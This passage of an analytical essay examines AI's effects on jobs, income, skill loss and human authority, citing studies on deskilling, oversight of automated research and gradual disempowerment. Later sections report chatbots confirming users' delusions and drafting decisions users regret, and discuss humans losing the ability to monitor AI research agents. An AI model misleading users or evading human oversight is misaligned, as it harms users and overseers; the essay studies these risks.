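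The most recent figures are more encouraging. US employers had 214,000 more job openings in October 2026 than in September. Openings rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, according to Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*. Both sectors are thought to be especially vulnerable to AI. Layoffs stayed near historic lows. However, these figures cover only one month, and the hiring rate did not change. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI may lead employers to post more jobs they have less intention of filling, which would make openings a less reliable sign of demand for workers.

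Some companies attribute job cuts to AI. In February 2026 the payments company Block announced that it was cutting its staff from 10,000 to fewer than 6,000 because AI tools meant it needed fewer people, as Benjamin Jones (2026) reports in *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs*. Companies that give this explanation want investors to believe it, and it may also be true. Whether the dismissed workers found other jobs matters more for the value of human work in general, and such announcements don't include that information.

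### Income from owning capital and from the state

If wages stopped being enough to live on, people would need another income. Korinek and Stiglitz (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications*, argue that it isn't enough for economists to say that technical progress *can* make everybody better off, because that generally takes redistribution. In the third row of the worked example, the owners of machines and other capital receive 940 out of 1,000. Replacing everyone's wages would take 60, or about 6.4% of the owners' income. This would be fairly easy to pay for, but people would depend on whoever could stop the payments.

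An employer who stops paying a worker usually loses the worker's output, and the worker can look for another employer. A government could reduce a state payment, such as the universal income that Restrepo mentions, by changing a rule, and it would lose little output if the recipients' work were no longer worth much. The recipients could not turn to another government without moving abroad. Laws and elections might protect them, but only as long as the government obeyed the courts and needed their votes.

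People who own capital depend on more parties, but may not need any particular one. Noema's *How The ‘AI Job Shock’ Will Differ From The ‘China Trade Shock’* describes *universal basic capital* as giving everyone an ownership share in the AI economy by investing their savings. If one company stopped paying dividends, someone with shares in hundreds of companies would barely notice. A government could still tax the income away or seize the shares, but taking everyone's shares would also mean taking those of rich and well-connected owners, who would resist. Small owners would benefit from that resistance as long as the law treated all shares alike. A government could much more easily target a special class of citizens' shares, or one public fund that held shares for everyone.

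Capital has its own weaknesses. An owner who sells it in a bad year or loses it to creditors may have nothing left, whereas a state payment comes again the next month. People also have to acquire capital while their wages can still buy it. Trammell and Korinek note that people who live mainly on wages save less of their income than people who live mainly on capital, so a scheme that relied on savings would do the least for those who most needed it. The state could give them shares instead. They would then depend on it for one grant rather than for every payment, and could spread their holdings across many companies before a later government reversed the policy.

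Restrepo also suggests treating compute as a public resource, like land, and distributing the returns. If the state owned the compute and paid out the income, it could withdraw that income as easily as any other benefit. The state would have to give people ownership of the compute to make them more independent.

Governments of countries without large AI companies could not easily tax profits made abroad, so their people might depend on owning foreign shares or on foreign aid. The government of the country where the companies are based could freeze the shares and cancel the aid, and the people who depended on them would have no vote there.

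Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three US presidents, would rather keep people in paid work. Irwin and Brown report that he wants to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services, because workers with several job offers can demand better pay and conditions. A government could later stop funding these jobs, but it would lose the care and teaching they provided, and families who relied on those services would have their own reasons to object.

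## Whether people would keep the skills to manage without machines

People with an income could buy food from machines without knowing how to grow any. Emerson's reasoning implies that people who can still do a job themselves have an alternative to the machine, even if they seldom use it. *Deskilling* is the loss of that ability because a machine does the work.

### Forgetting, never learning, and training no successors

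People could lose skills to machines in three ways. A doctor who always has AI help with scans may get worse at reading them alone. A student who starts out with AI may never learn to read them. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) notes that this is now called *never-skilling* in medical education. A profession may also stop training successors, so that the skill disappears as its members retire.

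Forgotten skills are the easiest to recover, since people usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. Someone who never learned needs the full training and a teacher. When a profession has nearly died out, the shortage of teachers limits how fast it can recover. Suppose a country needs 100,000 experts and has 1,000 left, each of whom can train two people at a time in a five-year course. Their number triples every five years, so after twenty years there are still only 81,000, even if every graduate starts teaching at once and nobody retires. With no experts left, people would have to work from books and by trial and error, as in Lee's example of the chip industry.

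The second and third losses are also hard to notice. Data on AI use mostly show how today's workers apply skills they already have. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that such data do not show whether the next generation is learning those skills. Employers are hiring fewer young people for jobs exposed to AI, which is one reason to think that fewer young people are learning them.

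### Doctors working without their AI

The best-known evidence that experts lose skills when they use AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021. The system marked possible growths on the screen and was used on some days but not others. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they did so in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI.

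The doctors' adenoma detection rate without AI fell by about a fifth after they started using it, but lost skill may not account for the whole drop. Poland suspended its screening programme during the study, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures nearly doubled. Even with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower share than before they had it. A loss of skill that shows only when the AI is off cannot explain that. Either the AI made the doctors less attentive every day, or something else had changed, such as the patients or the workload. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy stayed the same.

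A Norwegian trial with a different design found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres wide in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of patients in the three phases. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the trial found no significant difference between the first and final rates in either group.

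Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' unaided work may have got worse only temporarily, because they were still using AI on other days at the time. But the less experienced Norwegians had gained more than a year of practice by the last phase, which could hide a loss of skill, and two of them did fewer than 20 colonoscopies in that phase. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. A lasting loss among experienced doctors is therefore possible but unproven.

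### Learners who get the answer from AI

The evidence that AI can keep people from learning is stronger, because it includes randomised experiments. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 students. It took place at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023, over four 90-minute mathematics sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some students practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints and withheld answers, and some with no AI.

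During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better than those without AI, and students with the hint-giving version did 127% better. On a later test without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% worse than those who had practised without AI. Students who had received hints did about as well as that group, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. The hints prevented the harm but did not raise test scores, so a teacher who saw only the practice scores would have misjudged both groups of chatbot users.

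Adults learning on the job can have the same problem. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 programmers did two tasks with Trio, a code library none of them knew. More than half had been coding for at least seven years. Half of the participants had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution if asked. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for the tasks, then took a quiz without AI. Participants with the assistant finished about two minutes faster on average, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They averaged 50% on the quiz, while the others averaged 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, which is the skill a person needs to check what an AI has written.

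Quiz scores seemed to depend a great deal on how people used the assistant. Four participants had it write everything, finished fastest and averaged 39%. Seven who asked it only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves averaged 65% and took only two and a half minutes longer. Two who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own approach, so those who asked good questions may have been better learners to begin with. Anthropic, which ran the experiment and sells coding assistants, had no commercial reason to want this result. But it is a single experiment, and participants took the quiz straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what they knew a month later.

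Data from real practice cover a longer period but cannot establish cause. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose records showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, except for those linked to the teams at two elite contests. One explanation is that entry to such contests depends on skill without AI, which selects for people who use AI to add to their practice rather than avoid it.

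### Help that teaches and help that replaces

Good AI tutoring should therefore be able to build skills. Three randomised trials reported in 2026 tested AI teaching aids in ordinary courses. Two found clear gains, but in the third the AI seems to have added little.

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports on 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone. For about eight weeks, teachers in half of the classrooms built every second lesson around Google's AI tutor. They set the goals, had students work with the tutor in pairs, and then led a discussion. These classes scored 0.26 standard deviations higher on the final test, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 60th. Students who were already strong in mathematics gained most. The tutor gave a direct solution in only 2.1% of its messages. Ghahramani (2026), in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI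 in Sierra Leone and beyond*, adds that requests for solutions fell from 25% of students' queries in the first week to 10% in the last. Google was testing its own product, although an outside firm wrote and ran the tests.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year experiment in 18 Tennessee middle schools with an AI tutor that also withheld answers. Randomly chosen grades used the tutor and Khan Academy's exercises, both made by Khan Academy, in remedial mathematics sessions. Students in those grades made small gains of 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about what the same exercises would be expected to produce without AI. The typical student sent the tutor no messages on two thirds of practice days and asked for help in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake.

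University classes that used AI tools designed by instructors gained about as much as the classes in Sierra Leone. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found a gain of 0.32 standard deviations on exams that students mostly took on paper under supervision. The uncertainty range is wide, from 0.06 to 0.59.

Bastani's experiment gives the clearest indication of what separates the two kinds of help, because it compared two versions of the same AI. For help to teach a skill rather than replace it, the learner must still do the reasoning. This alone is not enough, since students mostly ignored the Tennessee tutor, which left all the reasoning to them. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) compares other trials and finds the same inconsistency. In one, guided AI use raised scores on an unaided test by 0.86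 standard deviations and unguided use by only 0.09, while in another neither made a detectable difference.

*LLAMA LIMA* (Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues, 2026) combines 37 studies of AI in mathematics learning and finds a positive effect on average, which is larger when AI supplements a teacher's instruction. Schools could therefore use AI to produce more skilled people than before. Employers have less reason to use it this way, because they pay for finished work, and the four programmers who learned little were also the fastest.

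### Bainbridge's irony and the airline pilot

Keeping a trained person in charge of a machine does not keep that person's skills fresh. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial control rooms and aircraft. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when something goes wrong that the designers did not foresee. These are the hardest moments in the job, and the operator no longer does the routine work that used to prepare people for them.

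Watching a machine is a poor substitute for doing the routine work oneself. Bainbridge cited research showing that after about half an hour, people cannot keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens. She also noticed that the first operators of an automated plant do well because they learned the job by hand, which their successors will not have done. A company could therefore conclude from ten good years that its arrangement was safe, just as the operators who made it safe were retiring. Companies may need to spend the most on training for the most reliable systems, since the operators of those systems get the least practice.

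Airline pilots are a good test of whether people keep skills that machines have taken over, because autopilots fly most of a normal flight. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different parts of the automation turned off. The pilots could still handle the controls fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks of flying by hand, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Manual skills seem to last better than mental ones, which is a bad sign for professions that rely only on mental skills.

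In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift, and the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators found that the two co-pilots had never trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. The crash had other causes, including confusing warnings.

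Flying has nevertheless become much safer as automation has spread, so pilots' occasional failures to take over kill far fewer people than automation saves. Regulators also require pilots to stay in practice instead of relying on routine flights. US airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, and they regularly rehearse emergencies in simulators. But as Bainbridge pointed out, nobody can program a simulator to reproduce an unforeseen fault.

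### When nobody practises any more

People also keep up skills by belonging to a group that values them, and such a group can break up quickly. For years, teams of volunteers rebuilt the source code of old video games from the finished programs. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) explains that this work suits AI agents because a computer can check the result against the original. By autumn 2026, hobbyists could leave much of the work to the agents. On 15 October, the hobbyist site decomp.dev announced that it was closing and said AI had broken the community side of the work, according to 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (2026).

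No member forgot anything that day, and people can now rebuild more games than ever. But a beginner has one less place to meet people who know how to rebuild games by hand, and less reason to look for them. This matters little for video games but would matter more in a trade that people's safety depended on. Much of programming meets the same two conditions, fast checking and a machine that does the work well.

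E. M. Forster imagined the extreme case in his story *The Machine Stops* (1909). People live alone in underground rooms, and a single worldwide machine brings them food, air, music and conversation. It works very well for a long time, and it is not hostile. The people who understood the whole machine died long ago. They left full instructions, but each of their successors has learned only some of them. Repairs are done by the Mending Apparatus, which is itself part of the machine, and when it breaks down, nobody can fix it. People complain about the spoiled music and the foul air, then get used to them. When the machine finally stops, the people underground die, and the only survivors are outcasts who live on the surface.

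All three losses have happened in Forster's world, but the disaster also requires a single machine with no rival and a repair system that fails along with everything else. The failing repair system is the more realistic condition today, since companies already use AI to check and fix code that AI wrote. The people in Forster's story also had years of warning, but they no longer knew enough to recognise it.

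In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) argues that people could decline in a similar way even if AI acted in their best interests, and might lose the ability to think critically, make decisions and even care for one another. The experiments cannot support such a broad claim, because they tested narrow skills, such as finding polyps or using one code library, and most lasted between an hour and a few months.

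### Skills nobody misses

People have also been giving up skills since the invention of writing, and have lost many of them without suffering for it. Few engineers can use a slide rule and few drivers can harness a horse, and hardly anyone would want to spend the time it takes to learn.

This is a good reply to a general fear of deskilling, but it doesn't apply equally to every skill. A lost skill matters if people would need it when the machine fails, or need it to judge the machine's work:

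| Skill | When the machine fails | To judge the machine's work |
|---|---|---|
| Using a slide rule | Not needed, because another calculator is close by | Not needed, because a rough estimate will do |
| Playing chess at the highest level | Not needed | Not needed, because the result shows who played better |
| Navigating by the stars | Needed at sea if satellite signals fail | Useful for noticing a false position |
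| Flying by hand | Needed within seconds | Needed to notice a faulty instrument |
| Finding errors in code | Needed if the AI cannot fix its own mistake | Needed wherever automatic tests leave gaps |

Judgments about whether a skill is worth keeping can change. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s, when satellites seemed to have made it pointless, and brought it back in 2015 because of worries that an enemy might attack the satellite system. People deciding which skills to keep in case a machine fails should therefore also consider that someone might cut off access to a working machine.

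A second machine can sometimes serve as a backup in place of human skill. A company that can switch to another supplier's AI has an alternative, in Emerson's sense, without training anybody. This protects it against a fault in one product, but not against a long power cut or a flaw that both products share.

Judging a machine's work gets harder as the machine improves, and beyond some point a person's own skill may not be enough. If a machine produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that was too long for a mathematician to check by hand, independent programs could still check it. People can safely lose more of a skill where such checks exist. Most work has no such check, and a beginner who never learned to find errors cannot tell whether the machine has made one.

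### What practice and reserves cost

While people still do the job, practicing regularly without AI reduces their output only a little. Suppose a worker is twice as productive with AI and works without it one day in twenty. They produce half as much on that day, so their total output falls by 2.5%. If AI made them ten times as productive, the loss would be 4.5%, and however good the AI became, the loss could never exceed 5%, because they work without it only 5% of the time.

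In medicine, part of the harm from practising without AI falls on patients. At the rates in the Norwegian trial, a less experienced doctor who did 100 of every 1,000 colonoscopies without AI would miss polyps that it would have helped find in about eight patients. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so practising without it would have caused their patients no measurable harm. A hospital could reduce the harm by having a second doctor or the AI review the recording before the patient leaves, but this would take more staff time.

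Companies still have a reason to skip practice, because they would pay the 5% themselves while much of the benefit in a crisis would go to others. Airlines accept the cost partly because regulators impose it on all their competitors too. Exams without AI similarly give each student a reason to learn what the AI could do for them.

Once machines surpass people at a job, having people do it for practice only lowers output, so someone would have to pay them purely to stay in reserve. A rich society could afford this. In the earlier example, where wages are 6% of all income, keeping 1% of the workforce in reserve at the normal wage would cost 0.06% of output. But that 1% could not do everyone's work. Training the rest would take years, and a society that had lost its machines would need food within weeks. It would therefore also have to store supplies, hand tools and seed beforehand, and decide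 which few skills it would need immediately.

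## How decisions pass to machines while people stay formally in charge

People can keep a skill and still stop using it to make decisions. A doctor who reads scans well may come to approve whatever the machine reports, because it is usually right and other patients are waiting. The doctor still signs every report and could reject any of them, but the machine's reports determine most diagnoses.

### Formal and effective authority

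*Formal authority* is the right to decide, and *effective authority* is control over the outcome in practice. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997), which uses the term "real authority" for the second, explains how different people in a company can hold each. Shareholders have formal authority over the board of directors, but the top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often approve their divisions' projects with little scrutiny.

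In the model, a boss employs a subordinate to find a project, and both investigate the options. If the boss learns what each project would bring, she picks the one best for her. If only the subordinate learns this, he recommends the project he likes best and she approves it. She could overrule him at any time, but a project she picked blindly would probably be worse.

Let E be the chance that the boss is well informed and e the chance that the subordinate is. Let α (alpha) be the share of the best possible profit that she gets, on average, from his favourite project. Before the cost of investigating, she can expect this share of the best possible profit:

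E + (1 − E) × e × α

If E is 10%, e is 90% and α is 0.8, she gets about 75%, compared with 10% if she acted only on what she had found out herself. The subordinate settles 81% of the decisions, she settles 10%, and no project is chosen in the remaining 9%. She benefits from this arrangement even though his favourite project is often not the one she would have chosen.

Bosses lose effective authority when they have too much to supervise or too little time. Aghion and Tirole also find that bosses have a reason to give up formal authority, because people put more effort into finding good projects when nobody can overrule them. Organisations don't need to motivate a machine this way, so they have less reason to give it a formal right to decide. Effective authority could therefore pass to machines while people keep formal authority.

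### Why a sensible person stops overruling the machine

Suppose a machine and a person answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The machine is right 98% of the time and the person 90%, and their mistakes are independent, so a question that one gets wrong is no harder than usual for the other. On average, the results are:

| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Machine right | 882 | 98 |
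| Machine wrong | 18 | 2 |

The person and the machine disagree on 116 of the 1,000 questions, and the machine is right on 98 of those, or about 84%. A person who always kept their own answer would make 100 mistakes, while one who always deferred would make 20. To make fewer than 20, the person would have to distinguish the 18 disagreements in which they are right from the 98 in which the machine is right.

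When the person and the machine disagree, the odds are initially more than five to one that the machine is right. Overruling it therefore makes sense only with evidence that is more than five times as likely to appear when the machine is wrong as when it is right. If the machine's accuracy improved to 99.9%, the evidence would have to be more than 111 times as likely. The result does not depend much on whether the two make their mistakes independently. Even if the machine made mistakes only on questions that the person got right, it would still be right in 83% of the disagreements.

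People sometimes do have evidence that strong. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five missiles on their way from the United States. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged this a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to start with far more than five missiles. The system did not take that into account. An official who sees only the data the machine has already processed has no such advantage.

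### More decisions than anyone can review

A reviewer who can properly check 50 items a day can check all of a machine's output if it produces 50, but only one in eight items if it produces 400. At an error rate of 2%, the machine would make eight mistakes a day, and on average seven of them would be in items nobody checked. Checking all 400 in an eight-hour day would leave the reviewer 72 seconds for each, compared with nearly ten minutes each for 50.

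The reviewer has formal authority over all 400 items in either case. Higher output alone removes most of that authority's effect, without anyone deciding to reduce it. The company could hire seven more reviewers, but that would use up some of the savings from the machine. It could also have a machine do the reviewing, as Anthropic does with Claude's code.

### The argument from competition

An organisation that noticed all this might prefer to slow down and keep people deciding. According to the argument from competition, it could not afford to. The premises are:

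1. Handing decisions to machines pays, even after counting the cost of their mistakes.
2. Rivals will hand over their decisions.
3. Organisations that hold back will lose ground.

If all three are true, everyone delegates more than they would choose to if they could settle the matter together. Suppose two companies share a market worth 100, and each values control over its own decisions at 20. A company that drops human review while its rival keeps it wins 80 of the market. One company's payoffs are then:

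| | Rival keeps review | Rival drops review |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps review | 50 + 20 = 70 | 20 + 20 = 40 |
| Company drops review | 80 | 50 |

The company gains 10 by dropping review, whatever its rival does. The rival is in the same position, so both drop it and end up with 50 each instead of 70. But dropping review wins a company 30 of the market, so a company would keep review if it valued control at more than 30, or if its machine's mistakes cost enough to cancel the gain.

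For most companies, the first premise is not yet true of whole jobs. AI agents still fail at so many freelance projects that a company sending out their work unchecked would soon lose customers. The premise is more plausible where a mistake does little harm or shows up at once, as in much of programming. Whether the third premise holds also depends a lot on the industry. Customers may pay extra for a human decision, and a regulator can require every airline to keep its pilots.

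Some companies also say they will put human control ahead of maximum capability. Microsoft made this commitment for its new superintelligence team in November 2025 (Albergotti, 2025, *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*). This counts only a little against the argument, because Microsoft had not yet had to choose between keeping control and falling behind competitors.

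AI laboratories fit the argument much better. In *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, the journalist Kelsey Piper (2026) describes plans by OpenAI and Anthropic to hand most AI research to AI systems. People would read experiment results, review AI-written reports, and try to check that the systems were still doing what they should. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Piper argues that people do not have enough attention to monitor so many systems and would have to rely on AI to learn what was happening in the data centres.

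The review problem would be much larger with the research teams Piper expects, which would have hundreds of thousands of agents. If 200,000 agents each filed one report a day, 1,000 researchers reading 50 each would see only a quarter of the reports. Unlike the reviewer in the earlier example, the researchers might also not understand what they read. Piper quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that results become harder to interpret as systems become more capable. The UK AI Security Institute also finds that the most advanced models are becoming harder to oversee.

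Piper wants governments to regulate these companies and describes their plans in alarming terms, but much of the account comes from the companies' own statements. Spending suggests that the companies are serious about these plans. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. But the plans are not yet reality. Claude still works under human supervision even when it completes most of a research task from a single high-level instruction, according to the Associated Press's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026).

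The heads of several of these companies have called for slower development while continuing to automate their research, as the argument from competition predicts. This behavior isn't conclusive evidence for the argument, since they may also want the results for their own sake and might automate just as fast without rivals.

In armed forces, the pressure to defer to machines comes largely from lack of time. In March 2003, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet near the Iraqi border, killing both crew members, after the system classified it as an incoming missile. The Patriot's operators had formal authority over the launch. British investigators found that the operators had about a minute to decide, and that Patriot crews trained to react quickly and trust the system. If the operators had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its course changed.

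A crew that waits when the missile is real may die, so hesitating can do far more harm in war than in business. Mistakes can do more harm too, as the deaths of the Tornado's crew show, and this gives commanders a strong reason to keep people involved wherever there is time. Most armies also spend most years at peace, when slower decisions do them no harm. They may still delegate decisions to machines because they fear what a rival's faster weapons would do in a war, though we can't judge from one accident how strong that pressure is.

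Effective authority might also pass to machines when there is no rival. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that institutions will come to treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck. In this account, each decision that bypasses people leaves them less able to make the next one. Eventually, they still vote and approve budgets but no longer decide anything important. In Sahoo's simulation, people's capacity to object falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with standard safeguards. These figures come from assumptions built into the model, so they are not real forecasts. The feedback is plausible, though, because people lose some skills when machines do the work.

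### Chatbot users who hand over their own decisions

In all these cases, the machine is better informed than the person, or at least faster. The study of Claude conversations by Sharma and colleagues suggests that some people hand over decisions even when the machine knows less than they do. The conversations date from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small AI model filtered out those with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest for three kinds of risk, on a scale from none to severe:

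| Risk | A severe case | Share of conversations with severe risk | Share with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user forms false beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| The user's value judgements are not their own | The user leaves moral judgements to the AI | 0.01% to 0.076% | None found |
| The user acts against their own values | The user leaves many decisions in different parts of life to the AI | 0.01% to 0.076% | 0.018% |

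These shares are small, but if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, severe risk of false beliefs would arise in about 76,000 of them. Moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, but in less than 1% of those about software, which made up roughly 40% of all use.

The false beliefs were most often about what other people thought or felt, and users most often handed over decisions about personal relationships. Claude knows a user's partner only from what the user has told it, so Aghion and Tirole's reason for deferring to a subordinate, that the subordinate is better informed, does not apply. The users still asked for verdicts and scripts, and seldom objected to what they got. Some sent the messages Claude had drafted and regretted it at once, saying things such as "it wasn't me". They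 had kept all the formal authority, since nobody could make them send anything.

Training may not stop chatbots from taking over their users' judgement. Companies often train a chatbot with a *preference model*, a second model that scores its answers by how much people would like them. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 invented prompts designed to tempt Claude into taking over the user's judgement. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not much change how often this happened.

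The study also looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe risk rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest subjects. But people who rate conversations are not typical users, and the mix of raters may have changed.

The other figures have limits too. They cover one company's chatbot and treat each conversation separately, so they cannot show whether someone became more deferential over months. An AI model rated the conversations, although its ratings were within one step of human raters' on the severity scale more than 95% of the time. The counts of actual harm are probably too low, because people who regret following the chatbot's advice may never return to say so.

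### Spot checks and second machines

When there are too many decisions for people to review them all, the usual suggestion is that they check a sample. Aghion and Tirole describe a similar arrangement, *contingent delegation*, in which the subordinate acts without asking and the boss looks at the results afterwards. She can stop a project, but stopping it causes some loss, so she does so only when letting it continue would cause a greater one.

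Sampling finds common faults quickly but rare ones slowly. If a new fault spoils 5% of a machine's output, a reviewer who checks 50 random items a day has a 92% chance of finding an example on the first day. If the fault spoils one item in 1,000, the chance reaches 95% only after about 60 working days. A machine that produces 400 items a day would have made about 24 such mistakes by then. Spot checks therefore preserve effective authority over the machine's general behaviour, but not over each decision. They also require a reviewer who can recognise a mistake and an organisation that can tolerate stopping the machine. As the organisation comes to depend on the machine, stopping it becomes more disruptive, and fewer mistakes justify doing so.

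A second machine can check every item. Suppose it is also right 98% of the time, and its mistakes are independent of the first machine's. At 400 items a day, the two disagree on about 16, few enough for the reviewer to examine carefully. Both make the same mistake only about once every six days. The reviewer's opinion also becomes useful again, because when two equally accurate machines disagree, a person who is right 90% of the time should decide between them.

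But if the machines shared half of their mistakes, about four a day would pass because both machines agreed. Models trained on similar data probably share many mistakes. The arrangement also fails if the reviewer cannot judge the disputed items, as could happen in the automated laboratories that Piper describes. A second machine preserves people's effective authority over the disputed cases if it makes different mistakes from the first and people can still judge between the two. Otherwise, effective authority passes to the checking system.

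Evidence that people can easily check is a better safeguard. Aghion and Tirole point out that a boss who knows nothing about the options can still refuse to approve any project until the subordinate proves that it would not be disastrous. A computer-checked proof can provide such evidence for some programs, but it is of little help with a hiring decision or a diagnosis, where there is no exact statement to prove.

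### Liability and laws that require human oversight

Whether legal liability for a machine's mistakes leads people to check its work depends largely on who is liable. A reviewer liable for every wrong decision would defer to the machine more, because in the earlier example deferring leads to 20 wrong decisions per 1,000, while following their own judgement leads to 100. The pressure to defer would be even stronger if reviewers had to justify themselves only when they overruled the machine. Under such rules, reviewers keep their formal authority and can be blamed for mistakes.

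A company that is liable for a machine's mistakes can hire reviewers, buy an independent checking system or keep the machine away from decisions it handles badly. It will do so where this costs less than the damages it avoids. Liability therefore helps to preserve people's effective authority where their checks prevent expensive mistakes, but it would also encourage the company to remove people if that reduced mistakes.

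Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to provide for human oversight, including the ability to intervene or override the system's output, according to ConductAtlas' *Microsoft Responsible AI Principles*. Under the article, overseers should also be able to understand the system's limits and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to human review of some automated decisions about them.

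The ability to override is a formal power that even the reviewer with 72 seconds per item has. Article 14 comes closer to giving overseers effective authority when it requires that they understand the system, but understanding is much harder to check than the presence of a stop button. Regulators could measure it by slipping known errors into the work and counting how many the overseers catch. Airports already test their security staff this way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. If overseers missed most of the errors, the company would have to give them more time, better information or fewer cases.

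In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its in-house AI. The code would require the AI never to resist correction or shutdown, to communicate in ways people can understand, and to treat any breach of the code as a failure, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). The last rule is meant to stop a model from breaking the others to finish a task. *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Microsoft was not yet training its models on the code and planned to publish a revised version late in the year to guide development from 2027.

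If training a machine on the code worked, people would still be able to stop the machine, so they would not have lost control of it. Intelligible answers would also help them judge its work. But a machine that always obeys can still hold effective authority over people who never give it an order of their own, as the finance minister did over the king.

On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all countries to accept that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Britain will seek an agreement on this, the Manchester Compact, when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

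- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good.

The first of these describes effective authority fairly well, because it covers people's ability to notice a problem as well as their right to act on it. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee it. Faisal reports that the leaders of the UK AI Security Institute had written to Burnham the day before, saying that no known method ensures a model will consistently do what its developers intend.

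An international agreement could also require both companies in the example to keep human review, which one company's code cannot do. Each would gladly keep it if the other had to as well, since both would then end up with 70 instead of 50. But each would still gain by secretly breaking the rule, so inspectors would have to find out whether the people in charge were really deciding or only signing. That may be even harder to verify than a pause in training.

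## Whether governments would still serve people whose work they do not need

Laws that keep people in charge of machines only help if governments want to enforce them. One reason governments look after their citizens is that they depend largely on taxes from people's work. If machines did most of the work, that reason would weaken, and citizens might find it harder to insist that governments act on their other reasons.

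### The gradual disempowerment argument

Jan Kulveit and colleagues make the best-known version of this argument in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). It has three main premises:

1. Economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they needed people's work, taxes, military service and attention.
2. AI will remove most of this need by offering a more competitive substitute.
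3. People use their influence over each of these systems to protect their influence over the others.

If all three are true, people who lose influence over one system will find it harder to keep their influence over the rest, and may eventually be unable to regain any of it. Kulveit and colleagues think this could lead to human extinction, because keeping people alive and well takes substantial resources.

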